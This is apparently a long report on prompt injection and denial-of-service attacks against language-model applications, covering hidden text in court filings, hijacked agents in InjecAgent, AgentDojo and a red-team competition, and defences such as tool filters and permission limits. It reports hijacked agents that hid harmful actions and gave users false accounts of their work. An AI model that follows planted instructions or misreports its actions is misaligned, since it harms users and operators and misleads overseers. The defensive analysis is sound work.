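Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has tried to count such attempts. Its software searched nearly 6 million filings and flagged 116, of which people confirmed 40, or about one filing in 150,000, according to Veja's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*. The true number may be higher, because the software finds only certain kinds of hidden text. Some of the false alarms may come from the many orders in ordinary filings, such as requests to summon a party.

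### Attempts and proven effects

None of these cases shows that hidden text changed a decision. The Parauapebas defendant filed no defence, and the Connecticut court doesn't use AI to review filings. Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026) reports the Superior Court of Justice's claim that its AI tool neutralised the attempts it had found by May, but the court was assessing its own system.

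The known cases are also a biased sample, because they are the ones somebody noticed. If hidden text had worked on a lawyer's AI assistant, the summary or draft would have looked normal, and the lawyer would have had no particular reason to search the original for white text. Court records are therefore evidence that people try this, but not of how often they succeed.

404 Media ran an informal test by uploading Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asking for a ruling. ChatGPT ruled against him. When the reporters asked about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This is mildly encouraging, but it is a single trial with no control. The motion may have been so weak that any model would reject it, and a model's explanation of its own answer is poor evidence of what influenced it. A proper test would submit the motion many times with and without the hidden text, and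 do the same with motions that could reasonably be granted or denied.

People have tried the same trick outside the courts. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026) mentions jobseekers who hid text in their CVs and academics who hid it in manuscripts, and cites a July 2025 Nikkei report with "positive review only" in its headline. An academic journal sends a manuscript to other researchers, who advise the editor on whether to publish it. If one of them pastes the manuscript into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the hidden text may influence an editor who never used a model. Finding hidden text in a manuscript again shows only that the author tried to influence the review, not whether the attempt worked.

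Attackers can make money more directly by manipulating product recommendations. A seller can put text on a product page that tells a shopping assistant to rank the product first, or a fraudster can try to get a fake shop into the list. *Prompt Injection*, a customer warning by Dang from the association of German banks, describes hidden instructions on websites that make an AI system send people to fake sites. The article doesn't measure the risk. A researcher could do so by counting how often an assistant recommends a product with and without the planted text, while changing the order of the products in case the assistant favours whichever comes first.

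Recommendations also make it harder to say what counts as an attack, because sellers are expected to praise their products. A page that calls a car the best in its class may affect the assistant's ranking, and so may a sincere review. Judge Spader based his ruling on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". The same principle works fairly well for product pages. Praise that a shopper can read is advertising, but a seller who hides text from her and addresses it to the model is trying to influence her without her knowledge.

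### Whether readers act on the output

For each person the attacker targets, the chance of success is

P(model reads the text) × P(model writes the message, once it has read the text) × P(person acts, once they have seen the message).

Suppose a fraudster sends €0.02 to each of 10,000 bank customers, for €200 in total. One in ten customers asks the assistant about recent payments, the model shows the false request in half of those conversations, and one reader in fifty complies. The fraudster would deceive ten people at a cost of €20 each. These rates are invented, but at such a low cost the attack could be profitable even if nearly everybody ignored the message. The fraudster would also need 10,000 account numbers and would have to send the money from an account that the bank could trace.

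These cases provide the least evidence about the last factor. Geiping and colleagues leave it open, and Vissers and Van hamme call their message highly credible but report only that the assistant displayed it in a demonstration. People may trust the message because the customer has opened the real app and asked the question herself, and banks do sometimes ask people to confirm their identity again. But she asked for a list of payments, so she may find a request for her password odd. A bank could settle this by showing volunteers the same request in the app or in an email and counting how many comply.

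Judges and lawyers have more reason to be careful, and Brazilian courts rely on that. CIJMG expects critical reading of every AI draft to neutralise any hidden instructions that get past the filters. This should work reasonably well when an attack adds a strange claim or an unexplained recommendation, but it works much less well when an attack removes something. A summary that omits the other side's best argument can read normally, and the judge would have to read the filing itself to notice, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

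The lawyer on the other side may be a more likely victim than the judge. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, argues that this lawyer is more likely to run a stranger's document through AI software. He advises lawyers never to rely on an AI summary of such a document without checking the original. Checking every document would take a lot of time, but Smith points out that most documents in a lawsuit were written before anyone expected a dispute, when the writers had no reason to address the other side's software. Lawyers could therefore concentrate on documents written after the dispute began.

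### Blocking links, showing sources and marking text

An operator can use ordinary code to remove any link that is not on an approved list. The code doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it works even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions. If the dealer allows only links to its own website, a planted review can't put a link to a fraudulent payment page in the reply. The reply could still contain a false phone number, a false claim about a car or a biased summary. The dealer would also lose useful links, such as one to a manufacturer's recall notice, unless somebody adds them to the list.

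Showing sources helps the reader judge where a statement came from. If the banking assistant displayed the €0.02 transfer from a stranger beside the request to confirm her identity, the customer might well become suspicious. The application's code should attach the source, because a model that has followed an attacker's instructions could also write a false reference. Even then, the code may know only which records the model received, not which ones influenced a particular sentence. The reader also has to check the source, and if the attacker's instructions are in white text, she could open the original document and see nothing unusual. If a summary leaves out an argument, no source appears for it.

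Operators can mark third-party text for the model or for the reader. Smith reports that providers of legal software treat uploaded documents as untrusted, but accept that no system can guarantee a document is free of injected instructions. Role markers have the same limit. CIJMG also recommends filters that strip hidden text from documents before the model reads them. These filters remove white text but leave instructions that are visible on the page.

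Marking text for the reader works best if the application quotes it unchanged. The bank could show each description in a box labelled "written by the sender", so that customers would know the bank had not written it. The label is no use once the model paraphrases the description or follows an instruction in it, because the result looks like anything else the assistant writes. The bank could avoid this by keeping descriptions away from the model, but then the assistant couldn't answer a customer who asks what a payment was for.

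CIJMG also offers judges a prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions in filings and report any it finds. The same prompt tells the model to draft a ruling that fines the responsible party the maximum amount. This fits badly with the rest of CIJMG's advice, which is not to let the model make decisions and to ask the party about hidden text before fining it. In both the Parauapebas and Supreme Court cases, lawyers disputed who had written the text, and a finished draft could lead a hurried judge to skip that question.

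None of these measures addresses the simplest deception, a false review that contains no instruction. If a rival of the dealer falsely writes that a hatchback's brakes failed twice, and the assistant repeats this in an accurate summary of the reviews, the summary misleads the buyer even though the model has done what the dealer wanted. This is misdirection by its goal, and even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would repeat the claim. The dealer would have to control who can post reviews, as it would without a language model.

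## Misdirection attacks that make the application act

When a program carries out the model's output, the attacker doesn't have to fool a reader. The dealer's assistant can book a visit or send an email as soon as the model writes the tool call, so anyone who controls a few words of the output may also control what the application does. Even without tools, the operator can lose money if a court or tribunal holds it responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

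### From a planted review to a moved appointment

Suppose a car dealer's website has an assistant with a booking tool that can change appointments as well as make them. A rival garage posts a review of a hatchback on the site. Between remarks about the boot and the seats, the review includes an instruction for the assistant to move any viewing of this car to the following month. A customer who has booked a viewing for Saturday then asks the assistant whether the car is good on fuel.

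| Step | What happens | A check that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rival posts the review | Staff read reviews before the site accepts them |
| 2 | The dealer's code retrieves the review and adds it to the prompt | A detector scans the review for instructions |
| 3 | The model writes a call to the booking tool, with the booking number and a new date | Training makes the model less likely to follow the review |
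| 4 | The code reads the call | The code rejects tools that this request doesn't need, and bookings that belong to other customers |
| 5 | The code prepares to run the call | The site shows the customer both dates and waits for her to agree |
| 6 | The booking system changes the date | The assistant's account may add bookings but not change them |
| 7 | The model reads the result and answers the question about fuel | The code sends the customer a notice of the change, so that she can reverse it |

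In the first three steps, the dealer has to judge what a piece of writing means. From step 4 onwards, the code handles a tool name, a number and a date, which it can compare with fixed rules. It doesn't need to understand the review to check that the booking belongs to the logged-in customer.

That check wouldn't help here, because the booking does belong to her and the new date may be valid. If she had asked to move the appointment herself, the model could have written the same call. The booking system can't distinguish a change she requested from one she didn't, so the dealer would have to ask her to confirm it or make the booking tool unavailable when the model answers questions about fuel.

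NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications* recommends making each tool narrow. For example, an email tool might accept only a message number, an operation such as "reply" or "forward", and some text for the body. The code could check that the recipient is in the user's address book before forwarding anything. NVIDIA also advises developers to stop the whole chain when a call contains bad data, because one wrong result can become the input to the next tool.

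### A refund the chatbot had to refuse

The refund experiment by Geiping and colleagues is close to the dealer's situation. They gave LLaMA-2-7b-chat the role of a chatbot for an invented car dealer in Ohio. They wrote in the system prompt that all sales were final, that the chatbot's answers were legally binding on the dealer, and that it must never give a refund, whatever the complaint. A customer then asked for her money back on a $100,000 Honda Civic and added the 64 attack tokens. The model's reply contained an offer of a complete refund and a request for her bank details.

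The attack success rate was 100% on this model, 79.75% on InternLM-20b and 41.18% on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model. Each figure is again the average overlap between the replies and the target sentence, using a text made for that model. The two lower figures may therefore include replies that contain only part of the promise, which may be useless to the attacker.

A search restricted to tokens without letters reached only 9.75%, although the same restriction reached about 80% when extracting system prompts. Many of the successful refund texts contain scrambled pieces of the promise, including words for "complete" and "bank details". A search without letters can't use such pieces, which may explain the difference.

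If an operator connected such a chatbot to a payment system, it could pay what it had promised before anybody read the promise. Geiping and colleagues conclude that models of this kind cannot be allowed to make decisions on their own. Ordinary code outside the model can easily enforce the no-refund rule by looking up the order and refusing any refund that the dealer's policy rules out.

### When a chatbot's words cost money

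Geiping and colleagues based the experiment loosely on a real case. In December 2023, Chris White, a software engineer, noticed that the website chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, ran on ChatGPT. He asked it for a Python program and got one. His screenshots spread, and another visitor got the chatbot to agree to sell a car for $1, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* identifies the car as a 2024 Tahoe and quotes the chatbot calling its acceptance "a legally binding offer".

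Both outlets report that the offer was not binding. Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, shut it down on that dealer's site. Fullpath's chief executive counted 3,000 attempts to make the chatbot say silly things and claimed that 99% had failed, which would leave about 30 successes (Horwitz, 2023, *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral*). That is the supplier's own count, although Business Insider saw some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused. The visitors wrote their requests by hand, so an attacker didn't need the model's weights or a GCG search to get a promise out of a live product.

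A plausible reason the offer didn't bind the dealer is that nobody could honestly believe the dealer meant to sell a new car for $1, least of all the person who had talked the chatbot into it. This matters for other operators because a customer who asks a normal question and gets a believable wrong answer has a much stronger case against them.

Jake Moffatt was such a customer. After Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt read in an answer from Air Canada's chatbot that a traveller could book a flight at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline did not allow applications after travel, and this rule was on a page linked from the answer. Moffatt booked two flights and applied for the reduced fare, but the airline refused. No attacker was involved, so the case can be used to judge how much a chatbot's wrong answer can cost by itself.

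The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, sets out what a claimant has to prove for negligent misrepresentation:

- The company owed the customer a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- The customer reasonably relied on the statement.
- That reliance caused a loss.

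Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 and should have paid $979.48, so the damages were $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them, so another company with clear terms might do better. *A Word of Caution*, a note from the Canadian law firm McMillan, points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all, but the decision's reasoning doesn't depend on that.

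Someone who types an attack into the dealer's chat window would probably fail this test, because they can't reasonably rely on an answer they know they forced. Indirect injection is more dangerous for the dealer. If a rival's review makes the assistant promise free servicing to a buyer who knows nothing about the attack, her reliance on the promise may well be reasonable. The negligence argument would then be about whether the dealer had taken reasonable care against a well-known kind of attack. No tribunal decided that question in the cases above.

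### How two benchmarks count hijacked tool calls

The legal question matters less with an agent, because the harm may be done before anyone can argue about what the words meant. Two benchmarks from 2024 measure how often planted text makes an agent use its tools for the attacker.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one, a user asks whether a dentist has good reviews, and a review contains an order to book an appointment with the dentist. The test begins after the agent has fetched the review, and the attack succeeds if the agent's next step is to call the booking tool. Thirty of the 62 instructions are for directly harmful actions like this, including transferring money and unlocking a door. The other 32 are for stealing data, and they succeed only if the agent fetches the private data and then sends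 it to the attacker.

An agent built on GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in 23.6% of the cases. The rate rose to 47.0% when Zhan and colleagues put a standard override phrase before each instruction. The same phrase lowered Claude 2's rate from 11.4% to 3.4%, perhaps because training had made the model resistant to that wording. In the data-stealing cases without the phrase, GPT-4 fetched the private data 32.7% of the time and then sent it out in 97.7% of those cases, so a check on the first unauthorised call would have prevented nearly all of these thefts.

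These rates exclude replies in which the agent produced nothing usable, because an agent that fails out of confusion hasn't shown that it can resist the attack. A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to call tools was much less vulnerable, with rates of 6.6% without the override phrase and 7.1% with it.

InjecAgent assumes the agent's first step and simulates the rest. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, let the agent carry out the whole task in a small artificial world with working tools. There are four such worlds: an office with email and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own user tasks and attacker goals, and every task meets every goal:

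(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases.

After each run, a short program compares the state of the world before and after. If the attacker wanted a payment, the program checks whether it was made. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge, because the planted text that hijacked the agent might also hijack the judge.

They report three numbers: the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack, the share it completes correctly under attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. An agent that stops working at the first suspicious word does well on the third measure but completes few user tasks under attack. For most models, the share of tasks completed fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack.

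On GPT-4o, the attacker reached the goal in 47.7% of cases when the planted text addressed both the user and the model by name. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. The rate also varied a lot between the four worlds. In the Slack world it was 92%, probably because attackers controlled much of the text that the tools returned. One travel attack, which required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details, never worked. The agent often did only one of the two.

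A weak agent can look secure because it can't complete the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined high capability with better resistance than GPT-4o. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo can control for an agent's ability by giving it the attacker's goal as an ordinary request and checking whether it succeeds. The benchmark has grown to more than 900 combinations since 2024.

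### Results from 2026

The models in those tests are long out of date. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest newer test, a public competition. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

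In most scenarios, the agent had to take a harmful action and hide it from the user. One attack arrived in a marketing email while the agent was checking the inbox for urgent messages. The agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of an otherwise normal summary, so the user would have found out when she missed the deadline.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because competitors could see the conversation and knew which tool call they had to cause. A real attacker usually has to guess these details. But two features of the scoring lower the measured success rates. An agent that carried out the harmful action and then mentioned it usually counted as having resisted. Competitors also had to request a verdict before an attempt could count as a success, and they requested only 67,634, while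 the rate is calculated over all attempts. Successes kept growing roughly in line with attempts until the end, so the competitors had not run out of attacks.

Gray Swan also runs a fixed benchmark of 1,130 attacks over 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks in a Major* (2026). Anthropic published results from it in July with the release of Claude Opus 5, and Schneier quotes the main ones in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

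If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.2% would grow to about 3% over 15 attempts. The measured 2.0% is lower, which suggests that a few scenarios account for many of the successes while attacks always fail in others. An operator can't tell from an average which kind of scenario its own application resembles.

The setting also makes a large difference. The table shows results that Anthropic published for its own models, with and without safeguards outside the model. The first row comes from Anthropic directly, the second from VentureBeat, the third from a later VentureBeat article, and the last from The Space Lab.

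| Model and setting | What the rate counts | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 in a browser | Successful attacks, with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen | A success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 writing code | Single attempts | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Opus 5 in a browser | Successful attacks over 129 scenarios | 3.70% | 0% |

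The rows measure different things, so they can't be read as a trend. Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 scored 0% over 200 attempts in a coding test, which looks better than its successor's 7.03%, but the tests may well have used different attacks or environments.

Opus 5's safeguards scan whatever the model reads for injected instructions, and a separate classifier reviews risky actions before they run. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose at random, and they can study a safeguard once it is public. In *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security services, claims successful attacks on the leading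 models of every provider in office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

### An agent hijacked through a bug report

Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026) describes a documented case from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A programmer can connect an agent to GitHub through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common way of giving models access to tools. Someone hid instructions in an issue, a public report of a bug or a request. The agent read the issue, followed the instructions and sent out data from private repositories.

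The attacker's goal was to steal data, and the agent didn't change a booking or buy anything. But every step it took was an action its owner had not authorised. An attacker could use the same route to alter the code if the agent had write permission. The article also describes how a hijacked research agent could pass hidden instructions to a financial agent, which would then make trades that nobody intended, but it doesn't report that this has happened.

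An agent doesn't need access to private repositories while it reads public issues. If its account had been limited to the public project, the hidden text could still have hijacked the agent, but the agent couldn't have reached any private data.

### What the protections guarantee

Training makes a model less likely to follow planted text but doesn't guarantee that it will resist the next attack. More training examples don't always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang and Stockholm used two automatic attack tools on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's attacks, then tried three new attacks on 40 difficult tasks.

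In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy with *more* training examples in 19 of the 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. The numbers are small, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups. The researchers think this happened because a tool that finds a working trick keeps rewording it, so the larger collection mostly contained reworded versions of the same tricks.

They then built a system that rewards new kinds of attack and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded against these agents less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Without an attack, the hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its tasks, up from 61.86% before hardening.

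Detection can interfere much more with users' tasks. In one test, the PromptGuard detector blocked slightly more attacks than the trained agent, but it discards any document it flags, including the parts the user needs. The agent it protected finished only 16.19% of users' tasks. In AgentDojo, a detector that stopped the agent at every alarm also raised too many false alarms. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive testing, in which the attacker revises the attack after seeing the defence, has defeated many published filters, including some with a reported attack success rate of zero.

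In theory, user confirmation guarantees protection, since the action can't run until somebody agrees. NVIDIA recommends asking for permission again before each sensitive action and summarizing what is about to happen. The application's code should write that summary from the tool call. In the competition, hijacked agents gave users false accounts of what they had done, so a summary written by the model could describe a payment as a routine check. People also get used to clicking "yes". If the dealer asks customers to confirm every stock search, they will probably pay less attention when the question is about money.

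Minimal permissions don't reduce the number of successful attacks, but they limit what each one can do. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on an assistant and each has a 0.2% chance of success, so the operator should expect two successes. If the refund tool can pay at most £50, the expected loss is at most £100. With a £5,000 maximum, it is at most £10,000. These limits on losses hold however persuasive the attack text is, provided that the payment code enforces the maximum and one successful attack can't trigger many small refunds.

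### Choosing the tools before reading the text

Permissions are usually fixed in advance for the whole application, but a single task often needs far fewer. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a design called a *tool filter*, which narrows the permissions for each task:

1. The model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no emails, web pages or records.
2. It names the tools that the request requires.
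3. The code takes away all the others.
4. The agent carries out the task with the remaining tools and reads whatever text it needs.

If a salesperson asks the dealer's assistant to summarise a stranger's email, the model should decide before reading the email that it doesn't need the booking tool or the tool for sending email. It loses access to both tools before it sees the message, so even a persuasive argument for sending the customer list to an outside address can't influence which tools it has.

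On GPT-4o, the tool filter reduced the attack success rate to 7.5%. It worked well because many of AgentDojo's tasks only require the agent to read, while the attacker needs it to write or send something.

In 17% of the test cases the filter can't help, because the tools for the user's task are also enough for the attack. For example, an agent asked to move a customer's appointment needs the booking tool, and a planted review could then make it choose the wrong date. If all the remaining successes came from these cases, the attack worked in about 44% of them. This is close to the 47.7% measured on the same model without a filter, as we would expect if the filter gives no protection once the necessary tool is available.

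With every defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, including the tool filter, the agent lost 15–20% of its utility under attack, so blocking the attacker's action did not fully restore the agent's ability to do the user's task. When there was no attack, many of the defences improved the agent's utility, perhaps because they put more emphasis on the original request.

The design also rules out some tasks. A customer can't ask the assistant to read the dealer's latest email and do whatever it requires, because the model would have to choose its tools before reading the email. Long conversations are also a problem, because if the agent keeps earlier text in its context window, planted instructions could tell it to wait until the user asks for something that makes the tool the attacker needs available. AgentDojo did not test this, but an operator could prevent it by clearing untrusted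 text between tasks.

Stricter designs use a planner that decides which tools to call but never reads the untrusted text. Separate agents read the text and return their results under labels such as "summary 1". The planner can pass on these labels without reading the results, so hidden instructions in an email can't reach it.

They can still affect the result. In an example from Debenedetti and colleagues, a user asks for a hotel recommendation, and one listing contains an instruction to always choose that hotel. The planner calls the correct tools in the correct order, but the agent that reads the listings returns the attacker's hotel. If the user has also asked the assistant to book the recommended hotel, she pays for it.

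## Denial-of-service attacks on cost and availability

A denial-of-service attack does harm by making an application do too much work or by stopping it from answering. Unlike a rival who wants to move a customer's viewing, the attacker doesn't need the dealer's booking tool to do anything wrong. The dealer may get a huge bill from the model's provider, or customers may wait minutes for a reply. When the damage is mainly financial, engineers call the attack *denial of wallet*.

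Websites have faced denial-of-service attacks for decades. Usually the attacker floods a server with ordinary requests until it has no capacity left for real visitors. Each request takes about as much computation as any other, so the attacker needs many of them, and the operator can limit how many each visitor sends. With a language model, one short request can take hundreds of times more computation than another, so counting requests is a poor way to measure the load.

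### Why one request can cost more than another

A model reads the whole prompt in a single pass but runs again for every token of the reply. The computation therefore grows roughly in proportion to the reply's length, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *ThinkTrap*. Even a ten-word question can lead to a ten-page reply. Until the reply ends, the server also keeps intermediate results for every token in memory, which leaves less room for other customers' requests.

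*Reasoning models* add a second source of cost. They write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for these reasoning tokens even when they hide them from the user. A one-line answer may therefore use thousands of billed tokens.

An agent can repeat all this many times within one task. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, point out that if one model call can produce at most M tokens, an attack spread over n calls can use up to n × M. The input grows as well, because the code sends the conversation so far with every call. If each call adds k tokens to the conversation, n calls read about

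k × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 20 calls that add 1,000 tokens each, the model reads 210,000 tokens, although the conversation is only 20,000 tokens long at the end.

The dealer's customers pay nothing to use the chat, so an attacker who sends it requests spends the dealer's money. An attacker who plants text in a review doesn't have to send the requests.

### The long-reply experiment

Geiping and colleagues measured how far an attack could lengthen a single reply. They found it more effective to search for text that makes the model begin its reply with a repeated greeting than for text that makes the end-of-sequence token unlikely. Using GCG, they found 64 tokens, all from ordinary words, that made LLaMA-2-7b-chat begin this way. The model soon stopped repeating the greeting and produced gibberish at length.

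Without the attack, the model's replies averaged 128 tokens, and the longest of 50 was 178 tokens. Under attack, replies averaged 6,019 tokens, and the longest was 7,382. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, the average was 14,613.

The table prices these lengths at an illustrative $20 per million output tokens:

| Condition | Average tokens per reply | Cost per reply | Cost of 100,000 replies |
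|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 128 | 0.26 cents | $256 |
| Attack, random sampling | 6,019 | 12 cents | $12,038 |
| Attack, greedy decoding | 14,613 | 29 cents | $29,226 |

An attacker would need about 4.7 million ordinary requests to run up a bill of $12,038. The calculation only applies prices to reply lengths measured on an old model, and it doesn't show that a current model would write replies that long. Geiping and colleagues say that a better implementation would have limited reply length more strictly. A limit of 1,000 tokens would have kept the cost of each reply to 2 cents or less.

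### Plain requests for enormous answers

An attacker doesn't need a model's weights to get a long reply. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) tested nine types of prompt that simply ask for one. The prompts requested, for example, a thousand quiz questions, an endless poem, the full text of an old book, or a long calculation with every step written out. They sent 100 prompts of each type to nine models, four times each, and stopped every reply at 5,000 tokens.

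All nine models wrote much more than they did for ordinary chat prompts. Replies reached the 5,000-token limit most often when the prompt named an extreme length or asked for text that takes unusually many tokens, such as thousands of numbers written out in words. Asking for every item in a vast category worked less well, because the models refused between 45% and 93% of the time, usually briefly.

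Refusals didn't always save money, because several models, including GPT-5, sometimes declined a request and then wrote thousands of tokens explaining the refusal or doing part of the task. An operator who counted refusals as failed attacks would underestimate what the attacks cost.

These prompts also show that it can be hard to tell whether a long reply is the result of an attack. A teacher may really want a thousand quiz questions. Feiglin and colleagues call such long output *overflow* and treat it as a failure of length control that careless users can cause as well as malicious ones. The distinction matters less on the dealer's website, because hardly any customers need replies that long. At $20 per million tokens, the 5,000-token limit kept the cost of each reply to 10 cents. The study doesn't show how long the replies would have been without the limit.

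### Hidden reasoning behind a correct answer

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) introduces an attack that is harder to notice than a reply full of gibberish or quiz questions, because the user gets a normal answer and the extra work happens in the model's hidden reasoning. The attacker plants a puzzle in a web page or document that the application will retrieve, along with a reason for the model to solve it. On the dealer's website, the puzzle could be in a review. When a customer asks about fuel economy, the model works through the puzzle before answering, and she sees only a correct answer after a fairly long wait.

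Puzzles that are harder for humans don't necessarily make models reason longer. Across three models, a Sudoku took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suspect that a puzzle with many small steps gives the model more to check and redo. In most experiments they used *Markov decision processes*, which are planning problems with chance outcomes and rewards at each step. They had a language model write variations of these problems and kept the ones that produced the most reasoning.

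The largest increase, 46 times, came from OpenAI's o1 on a set of questions about short passages. The same model's results on two other sets help to interpret that number:

| Questions put to o1 | Reasoning tokens without the puzzle | With the puzzle | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short passages (SQuAD) | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times |
| Current facts (FreshQA) | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 times |

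The puzzle added 6,400 to 7,300 reasoning tokens per question, which would cost 13 to 15 cents at $20 per million tokens, regardless of the question set. The 46-fold increase is so high mainly because the original questions were easy.

The answers were mostly about as accurate as before. On FreshQA, o1 was right 95% of the time with the puzzle and 91% without it. Exceptions included Claude 3.7, whose accuracy on the murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%.

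Models released up to mid-2026 can still waste thousands of reasoning tokens on a planted puzzle. Kumar and colleagues argue that newer models are more vulnerable, but the results don't show a steady trend. On FreshQA, GPT-5 used about 3,600 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 2,180 for the earlier o3-mini, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. However, o1, which is older than o3-mini, used far more than any of these models.

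The researchers also planted puzzles in the files that coding agents read. The paper's abstract reports an increase of up to 17 times, but the largest in its results table is 12.7 times, from 722 to 9,175 reasoning tokens, for the agent OpenCode running Kimi K2.6. The largest increases for Codex and Claude Code were 4.3 and 2.8 times. Those two figures understate the waste, because both agents also wrote roughly four times as much ordinary output, including extra files for solving the puzzle. The software they produced passed all its tests.

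### Attacks on services with secret weights

Li and colleagues wanted to find a short attack text for a commercial model when they could see nothing but its replies. Their method, ThinkTrap, searches over a list of only 20 numbers, z. A fixed random matrix A turns these into an embedding for each position in a 20-token prompt,

E = Az,

and the program replaces each embedding with the nearest token in a public model's vocabulary. It sends the resulting text to the target model and uses the length of the reply as the score for z. It then tries new lists of numbers close to those that scored best. A direct search over a 100-token prompt could involve more than 400,000 numbers, far too many for a method that learns only one length from each request.

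The search was tested on eight models, with replies capped at 4,096 tokens. On four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, it produced a reply that reached the cap after using 10,000 output tokens. The other four needed up to 100,000. At mid-2025 prices, a search cost about 2 cents on DeepSeek R1 and 44 cents on a model the paper lists as GPT-o4.

An attacker would usually have to repeat the search for each model. Texts found for one model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens from unrelated models, and even from others in the same family. They worked better on models trained on the same DeepSeek data.

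The method failed on Llama 2. Li and colleagues attribute this to early models being unable to write long replies, but Geiping and colleagues got replies averaging 6,019 tokens from a Llama 2 model. Geiping and colleagues had the model's weights and used 64 attack tokens instead of 20, and either could explain the different result.

Li and colleagues measured the loss of service only on private and university servers, with the administrators' permission. One server ran a model with 8 billion parameters on four consumer graphics cards and received ten attack requests a minute. After about 80 requests it ran out of memory, and many requests failed. Capping replies at 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. The server still slowed down a lot with a cap of 256 tokens and stayed stable only with a cap of 128.

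This result probably reflects the server's limited capacity as much as the attack. Ten 256-token replies a minute come to only about 43 tokens a second. If the server couldn't keep up with that, ten ordinary customer questions a minute with answers of the same length would presumably have slowed it down too.

A stronger server, with eight data-centre processors and a 70-billion-parameter model, also broke down under ten requests a minute when it handled them in order of arrival. The paper claims that throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal. Its introduction links this to a server with 16 processors and five requests a minute, but the evaluation describes eight processors and ten requests, so the exact conditions are unclear. Li and colleagues sent only light, ordinary traffic to commercial services, so their results show that an attacker can cheaply make a commercial model write long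 replies, but not that a few such requests would take down a large provider.

### Repeated tool calls

In the attack by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker runs the server behind a tool that the agent already uses. The attacker changes the tool's descriptions and messages so that the agent has to call it many times and write out a long list of values each time. The server finally returns the correct result, and the agent completes the user's task.

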